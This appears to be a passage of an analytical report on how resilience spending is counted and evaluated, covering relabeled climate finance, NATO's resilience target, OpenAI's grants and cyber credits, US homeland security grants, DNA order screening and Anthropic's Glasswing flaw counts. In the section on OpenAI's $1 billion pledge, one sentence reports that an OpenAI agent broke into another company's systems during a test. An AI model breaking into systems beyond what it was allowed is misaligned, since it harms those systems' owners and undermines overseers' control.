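The increase could also be partly good news, because some ordinary projects may now include adaptation. Verschuur and colleagues welcome this practice and cite a $275 million transport project in Nepal where it would add only 3 percent to the cost. But the totals alone don't show how many of the newly labeled projects changed their designs rather than just their paperwork.

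Funders often reply that their critics use a different method. Oxfam concluded that the Asian Development Bank had overstated its adaptation finance by as much as 44 percent in the projects it examined from 2021–22. According to Eco-Business' *Are reports of climate adaptation finance being exaggerated?*, the bank stood by its figures and said it had followed the development banks' joint method. This reply is reasonable where people disagree about what counts as adaptation, as in Ethiopia, but not for the Vietnamese bridge, which the funder agreed was not adaptation.

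Recoding also misses most cases where committed money is renamed, because a project can be genuine adaptation and still replace another aid project. CARE found that 93 percent of the climate finance that wealthy countries reported between 2011 and 2020 came directly out of development aid. It counted climate finance as clearly new only if a country also exceeded the long-standing goal of giving 0.7 percent of national income as aid. Sixteen of the countries it assessed never did so in those ten years.

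The 93 percent figure covers all climate finance, including money for cutting emissions, and depends heavily on the baseline. A country that raised its aid from 0.3 to 0.4 percent of national income to pay for flood defenses would get no credit, although the money was new, while one that had always given 0.9 percent could get credit for renaming old projects.

Donors now have a stronger reason to stretch the label. At the 2025 UN climate conference in Brazil, countries agreed to at least triple adaptation finance by 2035. *Reaching $120 Billion in International Adaptation Finance Is Possible*, an article by the environmental research group WRI, interprets this as a target of about $120 billion. Developed countries provided $26 billion in 2023, according to Carbon Brief's *Five charts which explain the ‘gap’ in finance for climate adaptation* (2025). The agreement doesn't clearly state what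 amount countries must triple, and a climate finance specialist told Carbon Brief that it was "obviously deliberately vaguely written".

### NATO's resilience category

NATO has created similar conditions in defense. At the 2025 summit in The Hague, its members agreed to spend 5 percent of GDP on defense by 2035. At least 3.5 percent of GDP must go to core defense, and up to 1.5 percent can go to broader items such as protecting infrastructure, defending networks, civil preparedness and resilience, innovation and the defense industry.

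Under NATO's rules for core spending, a member can count only the military part of a project that also has civilian uses, such as an airfield, and only if it can identify or estimate that part. The broader category, which has a 1.5 percent target, has no comparable rule. *NATO's 1.5 Percent Infrastructure Target* (April 2026), a brief from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, said the category "has yet to be fully defined". NATO's official figures don't track progress toward the target, according to *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS. Estonia's prime minister says his country already meets the target, but outsiders can't check this against NATO's data.

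The best-known dispute concerns a planned bridge between Sicily and the Italian mainland, which Italy considered counting toward the NATO target. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Strait Bridge, US* reported that Matteo Salvini, the transport minister, saw an evident "dual use". The investment bank Equita, which called the idea "opportunistic accounting", estimated that the bridge could cost 0.2 percent of GDP a year at the peak of construction, according to *Italy disavows plan to count massive Sicily bridge as NATO spending* (Kington, 2025). That would have covered more than an eighth of the 1.5 percent.

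After the US ambassador to NATO objected, the transport ministry said that the state had already financed the bridge in full and that using NATO resources was not on the agenda. Counting the bridge would have added no protection, even if troops might one day cross it, because Italy planned to build it anyway.

Britain may meet NATO's resilience target mostly by counting existing spending. In June 2025 the UK government said it expected its spending to reach at least 4.1 percent of GDP in 2027 "under NATO's new estimate", and expected NATO to count spending on energy security and tackling smuggling gangs. It planned to meet the resilience part of the target by 2027, eight years early, according to the BBC's *UK vows to spend 5% of GDP on national security by 2035*. The IFS, a British public finance research institute, noted that the government had suggested it would do this within existing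 spending plans.

In 2026 a member of parliament asked which additional resilience capabilities the government planned to develop to reach the 1.5 percent target. The government replied that it follows NATO's definitions and referred the member to an earlier answer (UK Parliament, 2026). A target that a country can meet by reclassifying its budget gives it no reason to buy anything more, though existing spending on energy security and border policing may be well worth the money.

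Critics of creative accounting also disagree about which spending should count. The Heritage Foundation wants NATO to exclude domestic political priorities but would let members count physical barriers against migration. The Atlantic Council's *NATO’s spending pledge is no invitation for creative accounting* proposes bringing the broader spending into NATO's defense planning process where appropriate. Planners could then check whether a road or port fits an existing defense plan, which is a better test than whether it could conceivably have a military use.

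### Is AI resilience money relabeled?

The OpenAI Foundation's resilience program meets several of the conditions for relabeling. The foundation defines resilience broadly, classifies its own grants, and controls a company that benefits from looking responsible. The program's four areas also have older names that most people would use: biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI safety, and research on children and technology. Taylor listed the first as "biosecurity" in March 2026, and by June Zaremba was calling it "bio-resilience".

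A new label doesn't show that the spending is old, though, and all four areas fit their labels better than the Vietnamese bridge did. Model safety is the most doubtful of the four, since some definitions of resilience exclude it.

The share of a grant that is for AI resilience is harder to determine. Taylor's biosecurity area covers both natural and AI-enabled outbreaks. If the foundation adopted the development banks' rule, it would count only the extra cost of preparing for AI-enabled outbreaks, which might be close to zero for a monitoring system that detects both. That would be strange, since supporters value general resilience spending because it protects against many threats at once. A more sensible rule would let the foundation count the whole grant as AI resilience, but not count it again as pandemic preparedness. The $25 billion pledge is a simpler case. It also covers medical research,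 so quoting the full amount as AI resilience money overstates how much is for that purpose.

Past budgets suggest that the OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants are not renamed old spending. The foundation gave away $7.6 million in 2024, according to the grants website Granted AI, too little to account for more than $130 million in resilience grants. The grants don't seem to have replaced its earlier giving either. In 2025 it gave $40.5 million to community organizations. It then finished that program and committed another $50 million to it for 2026, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

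Even when a grant is new spending for OpenAI's foundation, it may add less than its full amount to the field's total spending. This happens if another donor would have paid for the same laboratory, or if existing donors leave because the foundation has arrived.

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) warns against societal resilience becoming "an empty buzzword". It notes that technology companies use the term to promote their philanthropy and to argue against regulation, with OpenAI among its examples. The concern is reasonable, but the paper assesses companies' conduct from public documents and does not estimate how much money has been relabeled.

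A broad resilience program isn't necessarily relabeled spending, because a funder can pay for everything from hospitals to schools with new money. To show relabeling, an investigator would need each grant's budget, purpose, and approval date, along with the funder's spending on the same activities before it adopted the label. A "new" resilience grant that matched a line in an older cybersecurity budget would be strong evidence, as would a cybersecurity budget that fell by as much as the resilience budget rose. Grantees' accounts from before and after the grant would show whether other donors had withdrawn.

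### Valuing OpenAI's $1 billion

OpenAI announced a $1 billion cyberdefense commitment in September 2026, but most of it isn't money. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the billion as credit against the company's own products. OpenAI is offering access to Daybreak, its cybersecurity service, to organizations with few resources, including water utilities, electric grid operators, local governments and community banks, and wants them to use the full amount within six months. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*, OpenAI has not said what discount the figure represents.

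Suppose OpenAI gives a utility credits with a list price of $100,000. The utility's staff have time to use only half of them, and it would have bought $20,000 worth anyway. If the computing costs OpenAI 30 cents per dollar of list price, OpenAI could announce a $100,000 contribution that costs it $15,000 and gives the utility $30,000 worth of access it would not otherwise have had. All three figures are correct measures of different things, but none measures how many security flaws the utility fixed.

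A week after the announcement, OpenAI offered verified government bodies the basic version of Daybreak at half the standard commercial price. It said the offer builds on the $1 billion commitment, which leaves unclear whether the discounts count toward it. If OpenAI met the whole commitment through half-price sales, customers would have to pay $1 billion to receive $1 billion in discounts.

The six-month deadline also looks ambitious. About 2,000 organizations and workspaces already had access to Daybreak. If only they shared the $1 billion, each would have to use $500,000 worth on average. The Next Web hopes the number will grow to 20,000, which would still require $50,000 each. It also points out that a rural water authority with a better scanner "still has the same two engineers".

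There is little sign that OpenAI renamed an old program. Its earlier Cybersecurity Grant Program offered just $1 million, and in February 2026 the company refocused it on deploying its own models at scale, according to Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have offered similar discounts anyway to win customers, since the discounts also put its models inside water systems and regional banks.

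OpenAI had reasons to want a big number. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and faced scrutiny after one of its AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. These motives are a good reason to ask for a breakdown, though they aren't evidence that the number is inflated. OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing separate figures for the list price of the access that recipients actually used, its own cost of providing that access, and its cash spending on training and support.

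### Making relabeling harder

The most direct remedy is independent recoding, in which funders publish each project's documents and people who don't work for them reclassify the projects under a written rule. Borst and colleagues show how to make this affordable by having a language model read everything and experts check a sample to correct its errors. Current models could read full project documents instead of two-sentence summaries if funders released them, but Hattle and colleagues complain that donors routinely limit access. Recoders can also be biased. CARE, for example, campaigns for more climate aid. Two teams with different views could code the same sample and publish how often they disagree.

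Funders can also count only the part of a project's cost that pays for resilience, instead of the full cost of any project intended to improve it. NATO requires this approach for core defense projects with mixed uses. Under this approach, the government with the hospital records system would count $25 million for backups and security instead of the full $80 million.

Cost-based shares make cheap measures look unimportant. The transport project in Nepal would earn credit for only about $8 million, even if the design change protected the entire $275 million investment. A funder with a spending target would then have a reason to prefer an expensive measure to a cheap one that works just as well.

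Neither remedy detects renamed spending, so a funder also needs a baseline year. It applies its new definition to its budget from before it adopted the label and reports only the increase since then. If a ministry spent $60 million in 2024 on projects that meet its 2026 definition of AI resilience, and reports $100 million in 2026, the increase is $40 million before adjusting for inflation. Someone other than the ministry should choose the baseline year, because the ministry would be tempted to pick one with unusually low spending. Auditors should also allow for existing trends, because a cybersecurity budget that had been growing by 10 percent a year would probably have kept growing under its old name. For a funder as new as the OpenAI Foundation, the baseline is close to zero and almost everything counts as an increase, so its grantees' accounts are a better place to look for relabeling.

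## How preparedness budgets grow without showing results

Even when resilience money is new and pays for relevant projects, a funder can spend it for years without learning whether it reduced any risk. US homeland security grants provide the longest record of this problem. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began giving states and cities money to prepare for terrorism and, to a lesser extent, other disasters. Much of this money pays for general preparedness, since a city can send the same crews and vehicles to a bombing or a chemical spill.

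Jenkins (2008) testified to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit agency, that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had distributed over $19 billion in grants since 2002 (*Homeland Security*). DHS could not measure from its monitoring whether the grants had achieved their aims. By the time GAO published *Homeland Security Grants* in 2024, the total had passed $55 billion.

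The cumulative total kept growing, but yearly awards shrank. DHS awarded an average of about $3.3 billion a year through 2007 and about $2.2 billion a year after that, before adjusting for inflation. So Congress was able to cut back, but it had little evidence about which grants it could safely cut.

### Where the evidence drops out

To help decide who got grants in 2007 and 2008, DHS first gave each state and major urban area a risk score that combined threat, vulnerability and consequences. Intelligence agencies supplied the threat rating, worth 20 percent of the score. The rest depended on things like population, economic output and important infrastructure. DHS assumed that every area was equally vulnerable and gave them all a vulnerability score of 1.0, so the formula couldn't show whether earlier grants had worked. A city that used its grant to become much harder to attack would have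 kept the same score.

Applicants then proposed up to 15 investments, and expert reviewers scored them on criteria that included their anticipated impact. DHS found that applicants who had accepted its offer to review their drafts scored 6 percent higher on average, which could mean they had better projects or just better-written proposals.

Recipients were then slow to spend the money. A city council might have to vote to accept a grant, and a state whose legislature was out of session could wait up to four months for approval. Jenkins reported that about $7 billion of the $19.6 billion DHS had committed for 2002–2007 was still unspent in January 2008. Most of this was ordinary delay, since recipients had spent over 99 percent of the 2002 money but only 3 percent of the 2007 money. Even so, Congress had to approve several more budgets before anyone could have seen the results of the first.

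Almost none of the evidence reached the reporting stage. DHS's annual funding report listed what recipients had bought, such as equipment or training, but didn't assess what they could now do. DHS also couldn't tell whether federal money had added to state and local spending or replaced it. Its officials said they had neither the metrics nor enough historical data to judge whether the investments had improved preparedness.

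Through a 2020 grant, DHS gave the Dallas–Fort Worth area $143,706 to sustain specialized emergency response teams in the city of Denton. FEMA, the DHS agency that manages the grants, recorded the project as complete by February 2023. An auditor can learn from this record that the work is finished, but not how the teams would have performed without the money.

### Do named priorities help?

In 2020 DHS began requiring recipients of its main preparedness grant to spend at least 20 percent of the money on four national priorities, including cybersecurity and the protection of crowded places. It raised the share to 30 percent in 2021, and by 2022 there were six priorities, one of them "community preparedness and resilience". If the main problem with general spending is that nobody specifies its purpose, these requirements should have produced better evidence of what the grant achieved.

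Most of the resulting evidence concerned compliance. GAO found that projects from 2020 to 2022 generally matched the priorities, and that recipients as a group spent more than the required minimums. FEMA put 280 of 7,413 projects on hold, some because they lacked detail or didn't fit a priority. It did little follow-up. Over the three years, it carried out 42 desk reviews, in which it examined records and interviewed staff, and five site visits. It made no visits in the first two years because of the pandemic. Of the 14 corrections it ordered in 2020 and 2021, 12 concerned recipients' policies and procedures.

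GAO checked whether projects matched the priorities, not whether they reduced risk, so its audit doesn't show that the projects failed. In a 2020 review, GAO had concluded that preparedness grants helped build emergency management capabilities, although gaps remained.

Election security shows how grant recipients can meet a spending requirement without much benefit. It became a priority in 2022 with no minimum spending level, and recipients spent 0.04 percent of their state grants and 0.1 percent of their urban grants on it. DHS then required them to spend at least 3 percent. Half of the 16 recipients that GAO interviewed had trouble meeting this requirement because they lacked expertise, already had access to other federal election money or saw no local need. One recipient bought a single security barrier, which it said it could use only for elections.

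DHS also kept no full record of why it chose its priorities. An evaluator checking in 2026 whether the 2021 priorities had been wise would not know which threats DHS had expected or how serious it had thought they were.

FEMA's grant program for ports gives projects that match a national priority a 20 percent increase in their score. GAO's *Port Security* (2025) found that FEMA had never assessed whether the increase leads it to fund more of these projects. FEMA could find out from its own files by recalculating the scores without the increase, which would be much easier than finding out whether the ports are safer.

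### Narrower programs with the same gap

DHS also runs a grant program for state and local government cybersecurity. By August 2024 it had provided about $172 million for 839 projects in 33 states and territories, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), or roughly $205,000 per project. GAO sorted the projects by function, such as protecting systems or recovering from attacks, and confirmed that federal officials had checked applicants' plans for 16 legally required elements.

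These facts describe the program's inputs and outputs. They are somewhat reassuring because the program promotes measures with an obvious purpose, such as backups and two-factor login. But they don't show how many recipients have restored a system from those backups, or how many break-ins two-factor login has stopped.

A much smaller program failed to produce evidence of results even though it addressed one named threat. In 2017 DHS awarded $10 million to 26 organizations to prevent violent extremism and required them to collect data on their results. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reports that DHS later reviewed four of the projects and found that they lacked the data it needed, such as repeated measurements of participants' attitudes. When Federal News Network asked GAO's Triana McNeil whether anyone had successfully intervened in a potential case of extremism, McNeil said GAO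 had no such information. By then Congress had provided another $10 million for a successor program.

The extremism program was narrow enough for a useful evaluation. Its staff could have surveyed participants before and after, and compared them with similar people who hadn't taken part. Nobody can now measure what participants believed before the program started. Naming a threat makes it easier to choose what to measure, but someone still has to fund the measurement and begin it before the program starts.

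### Why the spending has no natural end

A program needs a defined goal before anyone can say it has finished. DHS drew up a list of 36 capabilities, later 37, that the country needed for disasters. It described them in general terms and did not assign each city or state a specific, measurable responsibility. Matt Mayer, a former DHS official, told the Senate that the list was supposed to show which capabilities the country needed, where, and at what level. The government could then have put a price on preparedness and decided when to stop paying. But nobody had carried out a comprehensive, independent audit of what states and cities already had. *Are We Prepared?* (Mayer, 2013) concluded that the funding had become permanent, with "no endpoint in sight".

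Officials relied heavily on self-ratings instead. The average rating across the national capabilities fell from 62 percent in 2012 to 43 percent in 2013, after another year of funding. Mayer calculated that if the ratings were meaningful and $40 billion had bought 43 percent of full preparedness, the remaining 57 percent would cost another $53 billion, or 41 years of funding at $1.3 billion a year. He called these figures "pure fantasy". The same calculation with the 2012 rating gives about $25 billion and 19 years, so the lower self-rating alone roughly doubles the estimated remaining cost.

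Self-ratings also give states conflicting incentives. A high rating weakens a state's case for more money, while a low one suggests that it wasted what it received. Recipients of the cybersecurity grants must also complete an annual self-assessment, but it is anonymous, so they have less reason to distort their answers. Anonymity also makes the answers harder for outsiders to check.

Upkeep is another reason the spending continues. Suppose a city gets $100 million a year for equipment, and maintaining and replacing that equipment costs 10 percent of its purchase price each year. In the first year, the whole grant buys new equipment. In the second, $10 million goes to upkeep and $90 million to new purchases. By the eighth year, upkeep takes more than half of the grant, and improvement slows even if the city wastes nothing.

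Real grants follow this pattern to some extent. Port grants have paid for new motors and electronics to keep patrol boats in service. State officials told GAO that they worried about sustaining cybersecurity projects after the grant program ends. Officials from three states stressed that Congress should renew the program, while others planned to use different federal grants or their own funds. Upkeep is a legitimate cost, since an old backup system that nobody maintains may be worthless. But a funder can't tell from a flat capability score alone whether the money was wasted or successfully maintained what already existed.

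Congress also spreads the money widely. Under the cybersecurity program, each of the 50 states, Washington, DC and Puerto Rico gets at least 1 percent of the annual funds, and four other territories get at least 0.25 percent each. These minimums commit 53 percent of the money regardless of risk. In 2012, according to Mayer, Wyoming received $2.8 million in homeland security money. Over a third of the 31 cities that DHS had classed as high-risk each received less than that from their dedicated program. The comparison is a little unfair, since those cities could also receive money through their states.

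Ports are a partial exception. Eight port areas received over half of the $690 million in port grants that FEMA awarded from 2018 to 2024, even though its secondary goals for the grants include wide geographic distribution and steady funding from year to year. Spreading money can make sense if attackers look for the weakest target, but it makes evaluation harder and gives officials in every state a reason to defend the program.

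### Unmeasured does not mean ineffective

There is better evidence for natural disaster mitigation, which is work done before a disaster to reduce the damage, such as moving homes out of a floodplain. The National Institute of Building Sciences, a US nonprofit, estimated in *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019) that 23 years of federal mitigation grants would save society about $6 for every dollar spent. A 2005 study put the saving from FEMA's grants at about $4 per dollar. If preparedness grants do anywhere near as well, cutting them because nobody has measured their effects would be an expensive mistake.

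These ratios are estimates from models, not counts of money saved. Suppose a town spends $1 million on a flood barrier that will last 50 years and would prevent $5 million of damage in a major flood. If the chance of such a flood is 2 percent each year, the barrier prevents an average of $100,000 of damage a year. Analysts then discount the later savings, because future money is worth less than money today. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the 50 years of savings are worth $2.6 million today, or $2.60 per dollar spent. At 7 percent, they are worth $1.40 per dollar spent. If the yearly chance of a flood is really 1 percent, the two figures fall to $1.30 and 70 cents, and at the higher discount rate the barrier is no longer worth building.

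The method works fairly well for floods because engineers have river records, can estimate how much damage a given water level would cause, and can check how well a barrier worked after the next flood. FEMA generally requires applicants for mitigation money to analyze costs and benefits, as GAO's *Federal Hazard Mitigation* (2026) notes. An analyst could do the same calculation for a bomb squad, but would have no comparable record for estimating how often it will prevent an attack. A good average for flood projects is therefore only weak evidence about homeland security grants, and it doesn't establish that the next flood project is worthwhile.

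### The cancellation of BRIC

On April 4, 2025, FEMA announced that it was ending its largest competitive grant program for disaster mitigation, Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), even though the program had better evidence behind it. BRIC had offered about $4.8 billion over fiscal years 2020–2023, and communities had applied for more than three times as much. FEMA called the program "focused on 'climate change' initiatives and riddled with inefficiencies", as quoted in Granted AI's *$11 Billion in FEMA Disaster Reimbursements Are Stuck in Limbo*.

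Twenty states sued that July. FEMA's acting head then said that the agency had not ended the program, "contrary to publicity otherwise", according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026). In August a federal judge barred the government from spending BRIC's money on anything else while the case continued, and in December ruled that the termination was unlawful. FEMA reopened the program, with $1 billion, only after the states returned to court and obtained an enforcement order in March 2026. Applications closed on July 23. The ruling doesn't oblige FEMA to fund any particular project, and FEMA may still replace BRIC with a different mitigation program.

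Wider mitigation funding has continued. In November 2026, FEMA offered $400 million for reducing flood damage and awarded nearly $900 million in recovery and mitigation grants (Lawrence, 2026, *FEMA commits $1.3B to disaster recovery, resilience*).

The complaint about inefficiency had some basis. Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026), a blog post about a GAO report, says that by March 2025 FEMA had reimbursed only $62 million and closed 37 of 1,245 awards. FEMA typically took seven to nine months to review an application and award the money. After almost five years, BRIC had few finished projects, though it had many forecasts of future savings.

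That probably made the program easier to attack, but weak evidence doesn't explain the decision well. FEMA objected to BRIC's focus on climate and to how it was administered. If the government had been choosing programs by evidence of their effects, homeland security grants would have been a more likely target. The cancellation also came during a wider effort to review and terminate grants, which the president ordered in early 2025. The judge ruled on whether the government had the legal power to end the program, not on whether it worked. A program without clear results may be vulnerable when the politics change, but favorable forecasts don't offer much protection either.

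### What carries over to AI

AI resilience spending is still too small and too new to show the same pattern. The OpenAI Foundation's roughly $130 million in resilience grants equals about three weeks of US preparedness grants at their average rate since 2008. The claim that AI resilience could absorb money for decades without results is a prediction based on older programs.

The prediction is most plausible for spending on upkeep. A network that looks for new outbreaks needs samples and staff every year, whether or not it finds any. Cyber defenses may need even more upkeep, because AI models keep improving.

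Public money is more likely than private money to be spread widely. If Congress paid to protect hospitals, schools and small government offices from AI-assisted attacks, legislators would have the same reasons to guarantee every state a share that they had with homeland security grants. A private foundation doesn't have to satisfy every state and can stop funding whenever it likes. But outsiders know about the gaps in homeland security grants largely because GAO can examine FEMA's records and interview its staff. Private foundations have no equivalent auditor that routinely reports publicly on whether their grants worked.

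Unlike DHS in 2008, AI funders have not yet spent most of their money, so they can still record a baseline. Before a hospital receives a grant for better backups, for example, it can measure how long it takes to restore patient records from its current ones.

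## What threat-specific programs can count and what their milestones prove

A program against one named threat can set a baseline and a target more easily than a general program can. Its staff know how the harm would happen, so they can choose a step to block, test whether the block works, and set a deadline for passing the test. For example, almost anyone trying to engineer a pandemic virus would need synthetic DNA. Suppliers can screen the orders they receive, testers can send trial orders and count how many the suppliers catch, and a government can set a deadline for every supplier to take part.

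A test like this estimates e in the risk formula, the fraction of harm that a program removes, but only for the step it covers. How much total risk falls also depends on whether attackers can get around that step.

### Screening DNA orders

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a guide from the US think tank IFP, identifies synthetic DNA as the best place to intervene against an engineered pandemic, because nearly every route to one depends on it. Suppliers that screen orders check both the sequences and whether the customer is legitimate, as GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* explains. The US government first issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2010 and has since extended it to makers of benchtop synthesis machines, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*.

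Estimates of screening coverage depend on whether they count suppliers or production capacity. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Yet the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members pledge to screen, has long estimated that those members hold about 80 percent of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. Both can be true if a few large companies make most of the DNA.

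IFP estimates that roughly 80 percent of commercial suppliers must screen orders before the risk falls meaningfully. A funder who counted capacity could report that the world was close to this threshold, while one who counted companies would conclude that it was far away. Counting capacity makes progress look greater but is less useful, since most capacity serves harmless orders.

Detection rates also depend on what testers examine. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a Microsoft-led study in *Science*, which found that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that screening software missed them. After the developers updated their software, it still missed about 3 percent of the problem designs.

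A test of whole companies went much worse. Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers in an FBI-approved exercise filled trial orders that should have raised an alarm. The two tests used different kinds of orders, so the results don't conflict, but a high score for the software doesn't show that a company will stop a shipment.

Even good screening software can have very different effects when only some suppliers use it. If suppliers with 80 percent of the market each caught 97 percent of the dangerous orders they received, they would stop about 78 percent of all dangerous orders, assuming buyers chose suppliers at random. If buyers knew which suppliers didn't screen, the figure could fall close to zero. IFP therefore argues that partial coverage can work well as long as outsiders don't know who screens.

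A public list of suppliers that screen would let funders verify coverage, but it would weaken deterrence by revealing which suppliers don't screen. An auditor could instead test suppliers confidentially and publish only the totals. Legislation could also close the gaps. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion article from August 2026, supports a bipartisan bill in Congress that would require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, but adds that the technology has to improve too.

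### Planted software flaws

The best test of a specific defense comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US defense research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built AI systems to find and patch flaws in code without human help. For the final, the organizers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the systems found 54 of the flaws (77 percent) and patched 43 (61 percent).

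These are real success rates because the organizers knew how many flaws they had planted. In ordinary software, nobody knows the total.

DARPA has published two sets of percentages. Its results page lists 86 percent of flaws found and 68 percent patched, up from 37 and 25 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. The 86 and 68 percent figures match 54 and 43 flaws out of 63 rather than 70, so DARPA probably used a different total. Outsiders can work this out only because DARPA also published the counts.

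The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. According to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, 12 were in Java programs and six were in C programs. The teams supplied 11 patches, all for Java. The people who maintain the software had independently found and fixed one of the C flaws, so that fix was not a result of the competition.

Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. DARPA staff called this "super cheap" compared with human work. But DARPA's published spending total covers only computing and AI queries, not the cost of building the systems or persuading maintainers to adopt the patches.

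### Real software flaws

Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic launched in April 2026, applies the same idea to real flaws. Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could search their own software, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. Anthropic also scans open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Outsiders can check only this open-source work. The public dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains gives these totals for November 2:

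| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Findings that Anthropic and the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched 12 percent of the reported flaws, or 1.7 percent of the candidates. The 12 percent is the fairer measure of their progress, because they can only patch flaws they know about. In May they had patched 6 percent of the reported flaws (97 of 1,596), according to dashboard figures shared on a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

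Critics cite a much lower number. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck counts 217 fixes, only 15 of them since September, and calls the result "a staggering failure". VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has a commercial interest here. Cornelißen, in *Glasswing* (2026), traced the gap to two definitions. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report.

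The choice of definition changes the trend as well as the total. VulnCheck researcher Garrity recorded the dashboard figure as 421 in September (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). By that count, maintainers patched 208 more flaws in about two months rather than 15, though patching is still far slower than discovery.

The number of flaws found is also less reliable than it looks. The security firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the candidates they reviewed, but they reviewed only 17 percent of the total. They also counted flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers were unlikely to fix. Garrity found that, among flaws whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way.

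Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had a worse experience. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Stenberg received 45 reports from Anthropic, of which 34 are public. According to VulnCheck, the curl project has rejected 19 of those 34 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor, and has yet to assess nine. VulnCheck links these reports to a new scanner through which Anthropic sends some findings to maintainers without checking them first. If so, the 94.2 percent figure does not apply to the curl reports. But the scanner lets Anthropic report more flaws by leaving more of the checking to unpaid volunteers.

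By November, Anthropic had marked about 1,650 ledger entries as duplicates. Its claim to the benefit is weaker for these, because a flaw that someone else has reported would probably get fixed anyway. But overlap between searches can help estimate how many flaws remain. If one team finds 100 flaws in a program and a second team independently finds 50, 10 of which the first team also found, then the first team found about a fifth of the total. The program therefore has about 500 flaws, of which about 360 are still unknown. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, but it is a better measure of the remaining danger than a count of patches.

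Anthropic's largest number is the hardest to check. In October it announced that Glasswing partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The figure came from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. It did not say how many of these flaws the partners had patched. Some partners have published their own results, including Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Companies can usually act faster on their own code than volunteers can on a stranger's report.

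After Anthropic's first update in May, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected to the secrecy, complaining in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the company "just says 'trust us'". Anthropic has good reasons to hide unpatched flaws, since a description could help attackers. Its partial solution is to publish a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and any change to the text produces a different code. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has altered them. Other programs with secret results could use the same method, though it can't show that a flaw was serious.

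### Attacks prevented, and the cost of hurrying

None of these totals counts prevented attacks. A patch protects only people who install it, and Anthropic acknowledges that its count doesn't show how many have.

VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. It takes this as a sign that the flaws are less dangerous than Anthropic suggested. But attackers may also have ignored the other 440 because defenders fixed them in time. An evaluator could distinguish between these explanations by comparing similar flaws that maintainers patched at different speeds and checking whether attackers exploited more of those patched slowly.

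Anthropic's May update describes one prevented loss. Mythos Preview helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account. The case is good evidence because the bank could see the transfer, but it involved fraud detection rather than patching.

Patching can also do harm. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault grounded flights nationwide. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) that organizations are racing to patch flaws that AI has found, and that the rush can cause failures. The US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on such patching.

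There was no evidence that the outages had a common cause, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its own. Still, a program that counts only fixed flaws would record a patch as a success even if it took down a hospital's records system for a day. A program that sets patching targets should also report the outages its patches cause.

### Vaccines in 100 days

The best-known target for medical countermeasures (vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests) is the 100 Days Mission, which the UK proposed during its G7 presidency in 2021. It aims to have all three ready within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. As a baseline, CEPI, a foundation that funds vaccine development, counts 326 days from the publication of the COVID-19 virus's genetic sequence to the first authorization of a fully tested vaccine.

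*Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley et al., 2024) models the effect of meeting the target and estimates that a vaccine within 100 days would have prevented about 8 million deaths. Few resilience milestones are linked so directly to lives saved, though the estimate applies to a repeat of COVID-19, not to a different pandemic.

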